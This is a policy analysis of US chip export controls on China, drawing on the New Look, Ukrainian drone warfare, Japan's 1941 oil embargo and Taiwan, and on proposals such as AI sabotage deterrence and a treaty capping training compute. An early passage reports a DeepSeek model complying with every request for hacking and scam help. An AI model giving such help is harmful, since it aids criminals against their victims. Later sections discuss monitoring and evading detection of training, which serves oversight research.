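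CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), a commentary in favour of weakening China's AI developers, reports that CAISI found Chinese models closely aligned with the Communist Party's ideology. It also reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Some of the political slant may come from the training data, but if developers train their models to follow the party line, they could presumably also train them to refuse criminals' requests.

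A shortage of chips may still weaken safeguards indirectly if it pushes a developer towards publishing its model. A developer that plans to publish has less reason to build good safeguards, even if it has the resources, because other people can remove them. Once the model is published, the developer also can't monitor copies that run elsewhere or ban their users.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the weakness comes from shortage and how much from priorities. Many Chinese developers withhold the details of their internal safety tests, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8 in the same way as Kimi K3 would help, because Alibaba has its own cloud and income from other businesses. If Qwen3.8's safeguards were just as weak, it would be hard to blame a shortage.

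## What armed forces buy when money or soldiers are short

Like companies short of chips, armed forces short of money or soldiers find substitutes, and some are more dangerous than what they replace. The best-documented case is the New Look, the defence policy that President Dwight Eisenhower adopted in 1953, which cut the number of American troops and relied more on the threat of nuclear war. The case is evidence that a shortage can increase danger, but not that it delays weapons, because the smaller budget didn't stop the United States from building nuclear weapons faster every year.

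### What the country could afford

The United States spent 14.1 per cent of its GDP on defence in fiscal year 1953, up from 5 per cent in 1950, according to the Economic Report of the President's table *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*. Much of the increase came with the Korean War, which ended in July 1953. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on early 1953 describes how Eisenhower's National Security Council, made up of the president and his senior cabinet members and advisers, had by then been reviewing its policies in light of their costs for months.

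The National Security Council (1953) was openly split when it met on 7 October. The Treasury and the Budget Bureau thought the country was threatened both by Soviet power and by the damage that years of high military spending would do to the economy. Others wanted to pay for security first and balance the budget when they could.

Eisenhower worried most about how long the spending would last. The previous administration had left him a plan that called for roughly $20 billion more. He argued that Americans would make sacrifices for two or three years, but that no eloquence would persuade them to do so indefinitely, and the government would eventually have to impose compulsory economic controls. George Humphrey, the Treasury secretary, thought the government could squeeze the country for five years but not for twenty.

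The other side also had good arguments. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, complained that nobody had told the council what an adequate defence would cost, and that people proposed drastic cuts only in defence while the government spent $2 billion a year supporting farm prices. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, pointed out that Americans had never lived better and said it was foolish to insist that they could spend no more.

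The deficit that worried the Treasury was 1.7 per cent of GDP, and the United States has run much larger ones since. The limit on spending was therefore a political judgement, much less binding than a shortage of chips, but it still changed what the armed forces did.

### How a budget target became a nuclear strategy

In September 1953 Wilson asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what forces they needed for the 1955 budget. They asked for a modest expansion and said they knew of no justification for cuts. The resulting preliminary budget was $43 billion, against a target of $40 billion, and several council members objected.

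Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that he couldn't in good conscience propose smaller forces under existing conditions. But he said he might find a basis for cuts if the council let the chiefs assume that the United States would use nuclear weapons immediately in a war. Watson (1998) explains in an official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954*, that planners could then prepare for one kind of war instead of several, and that nuclear firepower would make up for having fewer troops.

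Three days later Wilson gave Radford what he wanted by telling the chiefs to assume that American forces would use nuclear weapons whenever it was to their military advantage. In the same letter he asked for a force of 2.5 to 3 million people, down from about 3.5 million. The savings target came first, and the chiefs then looked for a strategy to fit it. This is unusually direct evidence that an armed force turned to a more dangerous weapon because money was short.

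Wilson's letter also left out a limit that Eisenhower had set nine days earlier. On 7 October, the president had told the chiefs to count on nuclear weapons in a general war but not in "minor affairs".

At the end of October Eisenhower approved a new security policy, NSC 162/2. In it the National Security Council called for enough strength to deter Soviet aggression "at the lowest feasible cost", with emphasis on the ability to inflict massive damage in retaliation. In a war, the United States would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Allies would supply most of the ground troops to resist local attacks, so the policy replaced American soldiers partly with bombs and partly with other countries' soldiers.

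The National Security Council argued at length over the word "emphasis" when it discussed the final draft on 29 October. The Joint Chiefs wanted to weaken it. Admiral Robert Carney, the head of the Navy, thought it unwise to rely on a single capability, and objected that the country was changing its forces without reducing its commitments. He also reminded the council that the new chiefs had been told to cut costs before they took office. Eisenhower kept the word, saying that deterring a war mattered more than winning one and that the power to retaliate was the best deterrent. He refused to let the record mention the chiefs' dissent.

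By December the chiefs had agreed on a force of 2.815 million people for mid-1957. The Army would lose almost a third of its troops, while the Air Force, which would deliver most of the bombs, would gain over 60,000. The Army's officers on the planning committee protested that the limits on money and manpower forced them to make overly optimistic assumptions and take unacceptable risks. Officers from the other services, which were losing less, thought the risks acceptable.

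### Fewer troops and sixteen times as many warheads

The table combines the GDP shares above with Watson's troop numbers, the Defense Department's troop count for 1960, and warhead totals from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

| Year | Defence spending as a share of GDP | People in uniform | Nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
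| 1953 | 14.1% | 3.56 million | 1,169 |
| 1955 | 10.8% | 2.94 million | 2,422 |
| 1956 | 9.9% | 2.81 million | 3,692 |
| 1960 | 9.3% | 2.48 million | 18,638 |

US defence spending fell from $52.8 billion in 1953 to $42.7 billion in 1955, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 1997, Historical Tables*. The United States had one nuclear warhead for every 3,000 people in uniform in 1953 and one for every 130 in 1960. The arsenal's explosive power grew about 280-fold over the same period, as hydrogen bombs came into service.

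The Army bore most of the cuts. Between 1953 and 1956 it lost a third of its troops, and the money Congress let it commit each year fell by 45 per cent. The Air Force lost 25 per cent of its money and 7 per cent of its people, but grew from about 106 wings (its main combat and transport units) to 131.

The services also cut the transport they would need to get troops to a small war quickly. The Navy reduced its amphibious ships from 223 to 151 in two years, which left enough to land one and a third divisions instead of two. The Air Force reduced its troop-carrying wings. The chiefs had planned a reserve of troops in the United States that could move to any trouble spot, but at the end of 1954 it still didn't exist.

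Peace in Korea accounts for part of the fall in spending and troops. Watson doubts that it alone could have justified such large cuts, particularly as the government was also paying for new air defences at home.

Tight money is a weaker explanation for the growth of the stockpile, because the United States built warheads when money was plentiful as well as when it was short. The number of warheads nearly tripled between 1950 and 1952, while defence spending rose from 5 to 13 per cent of GDP. The stockpile also kept growing after the country had given up the New Look, and peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 (Department of Energy, 2024). The budget did affect how many other forces the president had and how early in a war the military planned to use nuclear weapons.

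### Yielding or nuclear war

In January 1954 Dulles announced that the United States would answer aggression by means and at places of its own choosing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The "New Look"* presents this as a way to avoid an open-ended commitment of troops around the world that could drain the country's resources. The policy appealed to many Americans after three years of war in Korea.

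Critics replied that nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over a small attack. If the Soviet Union backed an invasion in a distant country, the president would have to accept it or start a war that might destroy American cities. Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, told Congress that the cuts would impair the Army's ability to fight. His successor, Maxwell Taylor, argued in full for a wider range of forces in *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1960), after retiring.

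NSC 162/2 had already warned that as the Soviet arsenal grew, American nuclear weapons might do less to deter attacks on the edges of the Soviet bloc. The saving therefore depended on a nuclear advantage that the council expected to shrink.

The war in Indochina tested the policy within months. In spring 1954 France was losing to a communist-led independence movement. In Watson's judgement, American strategic air power was of no practical use in that kind of war. The United States didn't send its own forces to fight, and communists took control of northern Vietnam. The crisis also delayed the withdrawal of American units from Asia, which was supposed to supply the missing reserve.

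That summer the chiefs responded by planning for about 3.05 million people in uniform in mid-1956. In December the administration cut the figure to 2.82 million, then settled on 2.85 million in January. So when the policy ran into trouble, the government accepted more risk to keep the savings. Congress restored some money for the Marines and bombers.

Eisenhower's defenders can point out that the Soviet Union attacked neither the United States nor its European allies, while the defence burden fell by a third. The conventional war in Korea had been expensive and had killed tens of thousands of Americans, so a threat that prevented another such war would have saved both money and lives.

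But nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have attacked a less heavily armed America. The council considered a deliberate general war unlikely before mid-1955. Its reasons included the change of leaders after Stalin's death and unrest in Eastern Europe, as well as Soviet fear of retaliation. The policy's low budget also didn't reflect the chance of a nuclear war that neither side wanted, and no one can say how large that chance was.

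John F. Kennedy's administration turned to flexible response in 1961, and NATO formally adopted it in 1967. It called for enough conventional forces to meet an attack at its own level, with nuclear weapons used only if that failed. It cost more in dollars, but the economy grew so fast that defence took a smaller share of GDP in 1964 than in 1960, so the United States could evidently afford more military options than Humphrey had thought.

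### Cheap drones that steer themselves

American officers call the New Look the first "offset" strategy, meaning one that uses better technology to make up for the enemy's larger numbers. In 2014 Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, ordered a third such strategy, this time because cheap technology was threatening America's lead, according to Kantz (2016) in *The Third Offset Strategy*.

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and in early 2024 it ran badly short of artillery shells while Congress held up American aid. It made up for some of this with cheap first-person-view drones, small aircraft that carry explosives and that a pilot flies through a video headset. Ukrainian manufacturers commonly quote $400 to $500 for a basic one. A modern artillery shell costs several thousand dollars, and it usually takes more than one to hit a vehicle.

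The pilot's radio link is the weak point. Jammers overwhelm it with noise, and hills or trees can block it as the drone descends towards its target, so the pilot often loses the video in the last few hundred metres. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Even so, small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

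A small computer on the drone can finish the attack without the radio. Once the pilot has flown within sight of the target and marked it on the screen, software tracks it in the video and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot loses the picture. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. These figures come from the battlefield, not a controlled trial, and both sides keep changing their jamming, so the improvement may vary a lot from place to place.

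If the figures are roughly right, guidance saves a lot of money. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and hits its target 15 per cent of the time. Each hit then takes nearly seven drones and costs about $3,300. If guidance raises the price to $750 and the success rate to 75 per cent, each hit costs $1,000. At that success rate, the guided drone would cost less per hit than the ordinary one at any price below $2,500.

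This kind of guidance also reduces the need for pilots. The army needs one or two flights for each hit instead of seven, and every flight takes up a trained pilot who may be under fire. A person still chooses the target, but an army that is very short of pilots has a reason to go further and let the drone look for targets itself, or let one pilot supervise many drones.

Besides making drones more autonomous, both armies also respond to jamming by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the pilot's signals, so radio jammers can't block them. It adds weight, can snag, and limits the drone's range, but the drone needs no AI.

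### Why limits on data-centre chips miss these weapons

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can search for and select targets by itself. The drone contained a Chinese-made minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module that engineers also put in robots and smart cameras.

Nvidia sells its smallest Orin kit for $249, and a drone needs only one. By the company's ratings, the kit is about a sixtieth as fast as an H100, so it would take more than 40,000 kits to reach the 750-H100 threshold in the American rule of November 2026.

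Training the software doesn't take a large data centre either. Suppose a program that recognises vehicles needs 3 × 10^10 operations to examine a picture, and three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 100,000 pictures, 300 times each, would take 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could do that in about two hours at a realistic speed. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took over a million times as much computation. Bondar reports that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that they will run on cheap chips. These developers are more likely to run short of good pictures of camouflaged vehicles than of computing power.

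A government could also try to control the small chips. The United States and its allies have restricted chip sales to Russia since 2022, far more broadly than sales to China, yet the V2U drone still contained an Nvidia module. These modules are small, cheap and used by so many civilian businesses that middlemen can easily buy and resell them, as they did with ordinary tools and materials for centrifuge programmes. Controls may raise the price, but on the figures above, an army would still find the drone worth buying if the $249 module cost twice as much.

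### Military work that needs more computing power

Some other military uses of AI need far more computing power. An intelligence agency might want a language model to read a billion tokens of intercepted messages a day. A model like DeepSeek's R1, with 37 billion active parameters, needs about 7 × 10^10 operations per token, so two or three H100s could in theory handle this. In practice the agency would want many more, because chips rarely run at full efficiency and analysts would ask the model to reason at length about the messages. They would still fill only a few servers, and an army can download an open-weight model to run on them.

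A company needs large amounts of computing power earlier, when it trains the model. A country whose companies can't train leading models will have worse tools for analysing intelligence, planning operations and finding flaws in an enemy's software. Running thousands of AI agents at once, to attack many networks or test many battle plans, would also take a large data centre. Chip controls can weaken a rival in all these areas, but if published measures of China's lag are a good guide, an army that uses its country's best models would be only months behind.

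The nuclear and hypersonic simulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security named in its 2022 rule run on powerful computers. Better simulations help designers refine a weapon without testing it, but they aren't needed to build one. By 1960, the United States had built more than 18,000 nuclear warheads with computers far slower than a modern phone.

A limit on data-centre chips therefore affects AI used at headquarters much more than AI used at the front. It might even make small autonomous weapons more attractive to a country that is falling behind in large models, because they are one of the few kinds of military AI in which it wouldn't be at a disadvantage. This is only a guess, and China and Russia would want cheap drones anyway after seeing what drones did in Ukraine.

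### Cheaper fighting and the risk of escalation

With both the New Look and the drones, an armed force that lacked enough of something bought a weapon that needed less of it. But nuclear weapons left Eisenhower with too few options short of catastrophe, whereas a small drone carries a few kilograms of explosive at most and gives a commander one more option. By the reasoning of the critics who wanted flexible response, that extra option should reduce the pressure to escalate.

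Cheap drones let a country keep fighting when it would otherwise have run out of shells or infantry. That is very good for a country defending itself, but it may make the war last longer and kill more people. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may also be quicker to start a war.

The risk of escalation depends more on what the drones attack. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service released drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and struck long-range bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own operator. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and about 10 of those were destroyed. Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons, but a government that feared it was about to lose its whole nuclear force might do so.

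That fear dates back to the New Look. A draft of NSC 162/2 said the government would reconsider the whole policy if the Soviet Union seemed likely to gain the ability to destroy America's nuclear forces. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the government would ever be sure of the evidence or have time to act on it.

People flew the drones that hit the bombers, so that danger came mainly from low prices rather than autonomy. Autonomy would add to it if drones chose their own targets near a border or a nuclear base, where software might mistake one aircraft or vehicle for another and jamming would prevent anyone from calling the drone back. So far, the evidence from Ukraine that cheap autonomy lowers the cost of fighting is much stronger than the evidence that it makes a war escalate. But the evidence comes mostly from a war that was already at full intensity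 when these drones arrived, and a mistaken attack would matter far more in a crisis between countries that weren't yet fighting.

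## Whether cutting off a rival provokes escalation

A shortage can also lead directly to war if the country running short decides to fight while it still can. Japan did so in 1941, a few months after the United States cut off its oil. Some critics of the chip controls fear that China might reason the same way about Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

### Why a weakening country might attack first

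Strategists call an attack preventive if it is meant to weaken a rival before the rival grows too strong, and pre-emptive if it is meant to hit first when the rival is about to strike.

Suppose that winning a war is worth 100 to a country and that fighting costs it 30, whoever wins. It has a 40 per cent chance of winning now, but only 20 per cent in three years. Fighting now is therefore worth 10, and fighting later is worth minus 10. If peace lasts, the country's position is worth 25. Then:

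value of waiting = 25 − 35 × chance of a later war

The country is better off attacking now if it thinks the chance of a later war is above 43 per cent, so believing that war is inevitable can help cause it.

An embargo can greatly strengthen the incentive to attack by reducing the value of peace. If peace under the embargo is worth only 5, waiting is worth at most 5, and attacking now looks better even to leaders who expect no later war. An offer to lift the embargo on bearable terms weakens this incentive by raising the value of peace.

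### Japan's oil

By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and had allied itself with Germany and Italy. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, estimates that Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil and got 75 to 80 per cent of those imports from the United States. American oil therefore met about 70 per cent of Japan's needs, though Record elsewhere puts the figure at 80. The only other convenient source was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

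Japan had stockpiled about 54 million barrels of oil, according to CIMSEC, a website on naval affairs. In 1939 it had imported 30.6 million barrels and produced about 3 million, so the stockpile would have lasted about 19 months at that rate, and less in wartime. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war, as Morton recounts in *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history.

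The United States had been restricting other exports to Japan since 1940, including aviation fuel, scrap iron, steel and copper. On 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders decided to occupy southern Indochina and prepare to advance further south, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Japanese troops moved in around 25 July. The next day President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, against the advice of the head of the US Navy.

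Roosevelt meant to let Japan keep buying some oil and to tighten the restrictions when necessary. But Dean Acheson at the State Department and like-minded officials refused every application for a licence or for the dollars to pay. When Roosevelt found out the embargo had become total, he let it stand, for reasons that remain unclear. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade.

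On 6 September Japan's leaders agreed to be ready for war by the end of October while they kept negotiating. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, wanted more time for talks, but the army minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to withdraw troops from China, which Washington was demanding. Konoye resigned in mid-October and Tojo replaced him. On 5 November the leaders decided to fight if they had no agreement by the end of the month. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December to keep the American fleet away while it seized the Indies and their oil.

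Japan would have had a reason to fight early even with ample oil. Its navy had 70 per cent of the tonnage of America's in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected that ratio to fall to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944 as new American ships entered service. Congress had paid for those ships in July 1940, a year before the oil embargo.

### Whether the embargo caused the war

Historians still disagree about how much the embargo mattered. Bruce Russett argued that Japan would not have attacked without it. John Toland blamed American diplomacy for insisting on the liberation of China, which Washington had never intended to fight for. Early writers such as Samuel Eliot Morison held Japan solely responsible, according to Friar Musings' blog post *The Historiography of 1941* (2026). The post groups Herbert Feis with Morison, but Pash, in *The China Card*, reads Feis as stressing rigid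 American diplomacy.

Japan decided to advance into Southeast Asia more than three weeks before the United States froze its assets, which is the best evidence that the embargo only set the timing of the war. The Japanese government had adopted expansion into the region as policy in 1936, and by January 1941 its pilots were photographing the coast of Malaya.

However, the leaders who met on 2 July accepted a risk of war but did not decide to start one. Their decision came before the oil embargo, but earlier American sanctions were already hurting Japan and making the oil of the Indies more attractive. After the freeze, Nagano himself advised leaving the alliance with Germany and reaching an agreement with Washington. A deal was also possible in November, when Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil and a free hand in China. American officials drafted a temporary compromise,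 which their own military wanted in order to gain time, but never offered it.

Record's middle position is that Japanese aggression was the root cause of the war, which was probably inevitable by the end of 1941, but that the threat of economic ruin drove Japan's final decision to fight. That seems about right. The embargo almost certainly affected when the war began. It caused the war only if Japan would have stopped at Indochina with its oil supply intact, and Japan's 1936 plans give little reason to think it would have.

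The embargo failed as a deterrent, though. Acheson had reasoned that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. Several Japanese leaders also expected to lose a long war, but they thought the alternative was to give up their empire.

### How chips differ from oil

Chips, unlike the oil Japan needed for its warships, are not used up, and a data centre can run on the same ones for years. China therefore has no deadline by which its AI industry must stop. It also has more ways around the limit than Japan had, such as renting chips and improving its algorithms. And in return for chips, the United States has not demanded any concession comparable to the withdrawal from China that it demanded of Japan.

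A nuclear-armed country that falls behind in AI would still be very hard to conquer, whereas Japan had no such protection. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give any country a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces or a perfect defence against them.

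Leaders act on what they believe, however, and they may not agree with Fearon. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the same collection, thinks a preventive attack is most likely if a rival seems about to win the race and become far more powerful. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) reports that Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman have argued that the United States should tighten chip controls "to the limits of enforceability" if AI is heading for superintelligence. If Chinese leaders also expected superintelligence, they would have the most to fear from being cut off. Chip controls are therefore likely to be most provocative when their supporters consider them most valuable.

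Mueller also gives reasons why China might not want to attack. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy their work and then put it to better use. Attacking American laboratories would destroy what Chinese spies were trying to steal. This strategy makes sense while Chinese developers are only months behind. It would make less sense if the United States stopped the renting, smuggling and copying that keep them close, so better enforcement could make the controls more likely to provoke an attack, as well as more effective.

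### Taiwan's chip factories

TSMC makes Nvidia's best processors, mostly in Taiwan, about 100 miles from the Chinese coast. According to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors. TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its capacity is still in Taiwan.

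China might try to seize Taiwan's chip factories to get the chips it can't buy. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese state think tank, said that if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, China must take Taiwan and seize the chipmaker TSMC. Chen doesn't make policy, but the remark shows that people close to the government have considered it.

China might also gain from putting TSMC's factories out of action. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in 2025 that cutting China off from TSMC leaves it with less to lose if the factories stop, while American AI companies would lose most of their chip supply. China could stop the factories with a blockade or missiles, without invading.

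The usual reply is that the factories wouldn't survive a war. That is a strong argument against seizing them, but it doesn't answer Thompson, because a country that wants to deprive its rival of chips doesn't need the factories to survive. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. This is an important difference from the Indies, where Japan could expect to get the oil flowing again.

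Shared dependence is a better answer to Thompson. China still buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, and a war would also disrupt its other trade. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut China's GDP by 16.7 per cent in the first year and America's by 6.7 per cent. The chip controls remove only a small part of China's potential loss.

China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the AI race. The Communist government has claimed the island since 1949, and a 2005 law authorises force to prevent its formal separation. In March 2021, 19 months before the main chip controls began, the American commander in the Pacific told senators that China might try to take Taiwan within six years.

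So the controls didn't create the aim, but they could still affect the timing, just as the oil embargo affected the timing of an existing Japanese plan. We can only guess how much weight Chinese leaders give to chips. China hasn't attacked in the four years since the controls began, which suggests the controls haven't made war very likely, but a small increase in the risk would be impossible to see.

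### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the fear of preventive attack to restrain AI development. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", if one country tried to gain overwhelming superiority through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly interfering with training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. This threat is meant to stop any country from trying. The paper also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

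The threat of sabotage could restrain even a country with unlimited chips. A country short of chips could still make that threat, because missiles and saboteurs don't need large AI data centres. Cutting off a rival's chips therefore gives it a motive for sabotage while leaving it most of the means to carry it out.

The proposal has serious problems, many of them raised in Mueller's essay. Outsiders will probably struggle to tell how close a project is to AGI, so they may attack too early or too late. Developers can hide their work, spread it over several sites or protect it better. The victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish, which weakens deterrence and could lead it to blame the wrong country. Some attacks are so cheap that a government might try them even with little hope of success.

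Sabotage may also delay a developer only briefly, since engineers can restore a model from a copy and rebuild a data centre. The developer might then become harder to monitor, as Iraq's nuclear programme did after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas here a country threatens to attack a rival over its research, and the rival may regard that attack as the start of a war.

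Mueller also discusses reassurance, such as openness about AI projects or agreements to share technology. In the earlier example, reassurance would make peace worth more to the country that is falling behind. It could also make that country think a later war is less likely.

### What China has done so far

China's documented responses to American technology controls have been economic, not military. In December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons.

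China went much further on 9 October 2025, with new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Some of the rules covered goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. According to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025), the commerce ministry presented the measures partly as a response to an American rule issued ten days earlier, which extended American restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China was therefore retaliating against export controls in general more than against chip limits.

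Trump threatened higher tariffs, then met Xi Jinping at the end of the month, and the two governments suspended their new rules for a year. China had used its own control of a vital supply to get a concession without force. Japan had no comparable leverage over the American economy in 1941, which is another reason to expect a different outcome this time.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban 14 kinds of export and require licences for 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Exporters had to start registering their deals at once, before the rules were final.

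The licensing rules would cover the core technology of models trained on "important data" that either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models that meet the parameter threshold. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI would get simpler procedures. The draft would therefore do little about published weights, which are the hardest to control.

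It isn't clear that China's draft limits on technology exports were retaliation. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. An analyst quoted in KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* saw the draft as a response to Western rules on technological sovereignty. ChinaTalk describes the list as a collection of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. Beijing has used it that way before, adding algorithms in 2020 after Trump threatened to ban TikTok. The draft would be a weak reply to the chip controls, because American developers depend far less on Chinese models than Chinese developers do on Nvidia.

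Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), predicted that the United States would eventually respond with restrictions of its own. Five weeks later, the United States restricted remote access to chips. But that rule closed a gap in the existing chip controls, so it doesn't show that Cutler was right.

### Talks on AI safety

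The chip controls haven't stopped the American and Chinese governments from discussing AI safety. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

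Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote computing took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement on military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the agreement may have little effect.

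Nobody can tell from this whether the talks would have gone further without the controls. China may distrust American safety proposals because it suspects they are meant to keep it behind, but being behind may also make it more willing to talk. Beijing does sometimes break off talks over a grievance. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It hasn't publicly suspended AI talks over the chip controls.

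At the September summit, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Lifting the chip controls, which serve the same purpose, might have removed a Chinese complaint without making him any more willing to accept limits.

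## Agreed caps and voluntary pauses

Rivals would resent an agreed limit less than an export control, but each would have to know that the others were complying. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, would cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

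### A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP

The draft would let anyone carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would check that they used only approved methods. Larger runs would be illegal. That ceiling is low by current standards, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much compute, and Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 took 64 times as much. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep working on specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

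Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce the ceiling. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^24. Their owner could therefore secretly do a run that should have had approval, but would struggle to break the ceiling. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Officials would also track new chips from the factory, which is easier because few factories make them.

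The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But if methods kept improving threefold a year, in three years those 16 chips could match a run at today's ceiling in about ten weeks. If the improvement continued, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Inspectors would interview researchers to check that they were obeying the ban. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

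Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their AI projects. The agreement would still coerce outsiders, but the two leading AI powers would be on the same side. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

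### Why training is easier to restrain than inference

A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, because a developer trains it on trillions of words while a user wants only a few answers. R1, for example, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so an answer of 2,000 tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^14 operations. Training it took 4 × 10^24 operations, enough for roughly 27 billion such answers.

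A developer also has to finish training within months, which requires running thousands of chips at once, and outsiders can detect them. Someone who only wants to run the model needs enough chips to hold its parameters in memory. A one-terabyte model needs about 13 H100s, which would fit within MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters.

The draft can leave inference alone only because it assumes that existing models aren't catastrophically dangerous. If somebody trained one that was, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training, even on small clusters. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, explains that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. The developer might secretly keep one, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

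A cap on training therefore has to be in place before anyone trains a dangerous model. The timing is awkward because governments would have to agree before seeing such a model, which is what would be most likely to persuade them. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet build its own successor without people but might be able to in the near future.

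### Checking what the chips are doing

Even when chips are in a monitored data centre, inspectors still have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. Ansari reviews 20 ways hardware could help and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the furthest from ready.

Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's electricity use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests it was right 95 per cent of the time, but the operators weren't trying to fool it. Nobody has systematically tested such software against a developer who disguises training as something else, as a government breaking a treaty surely would.

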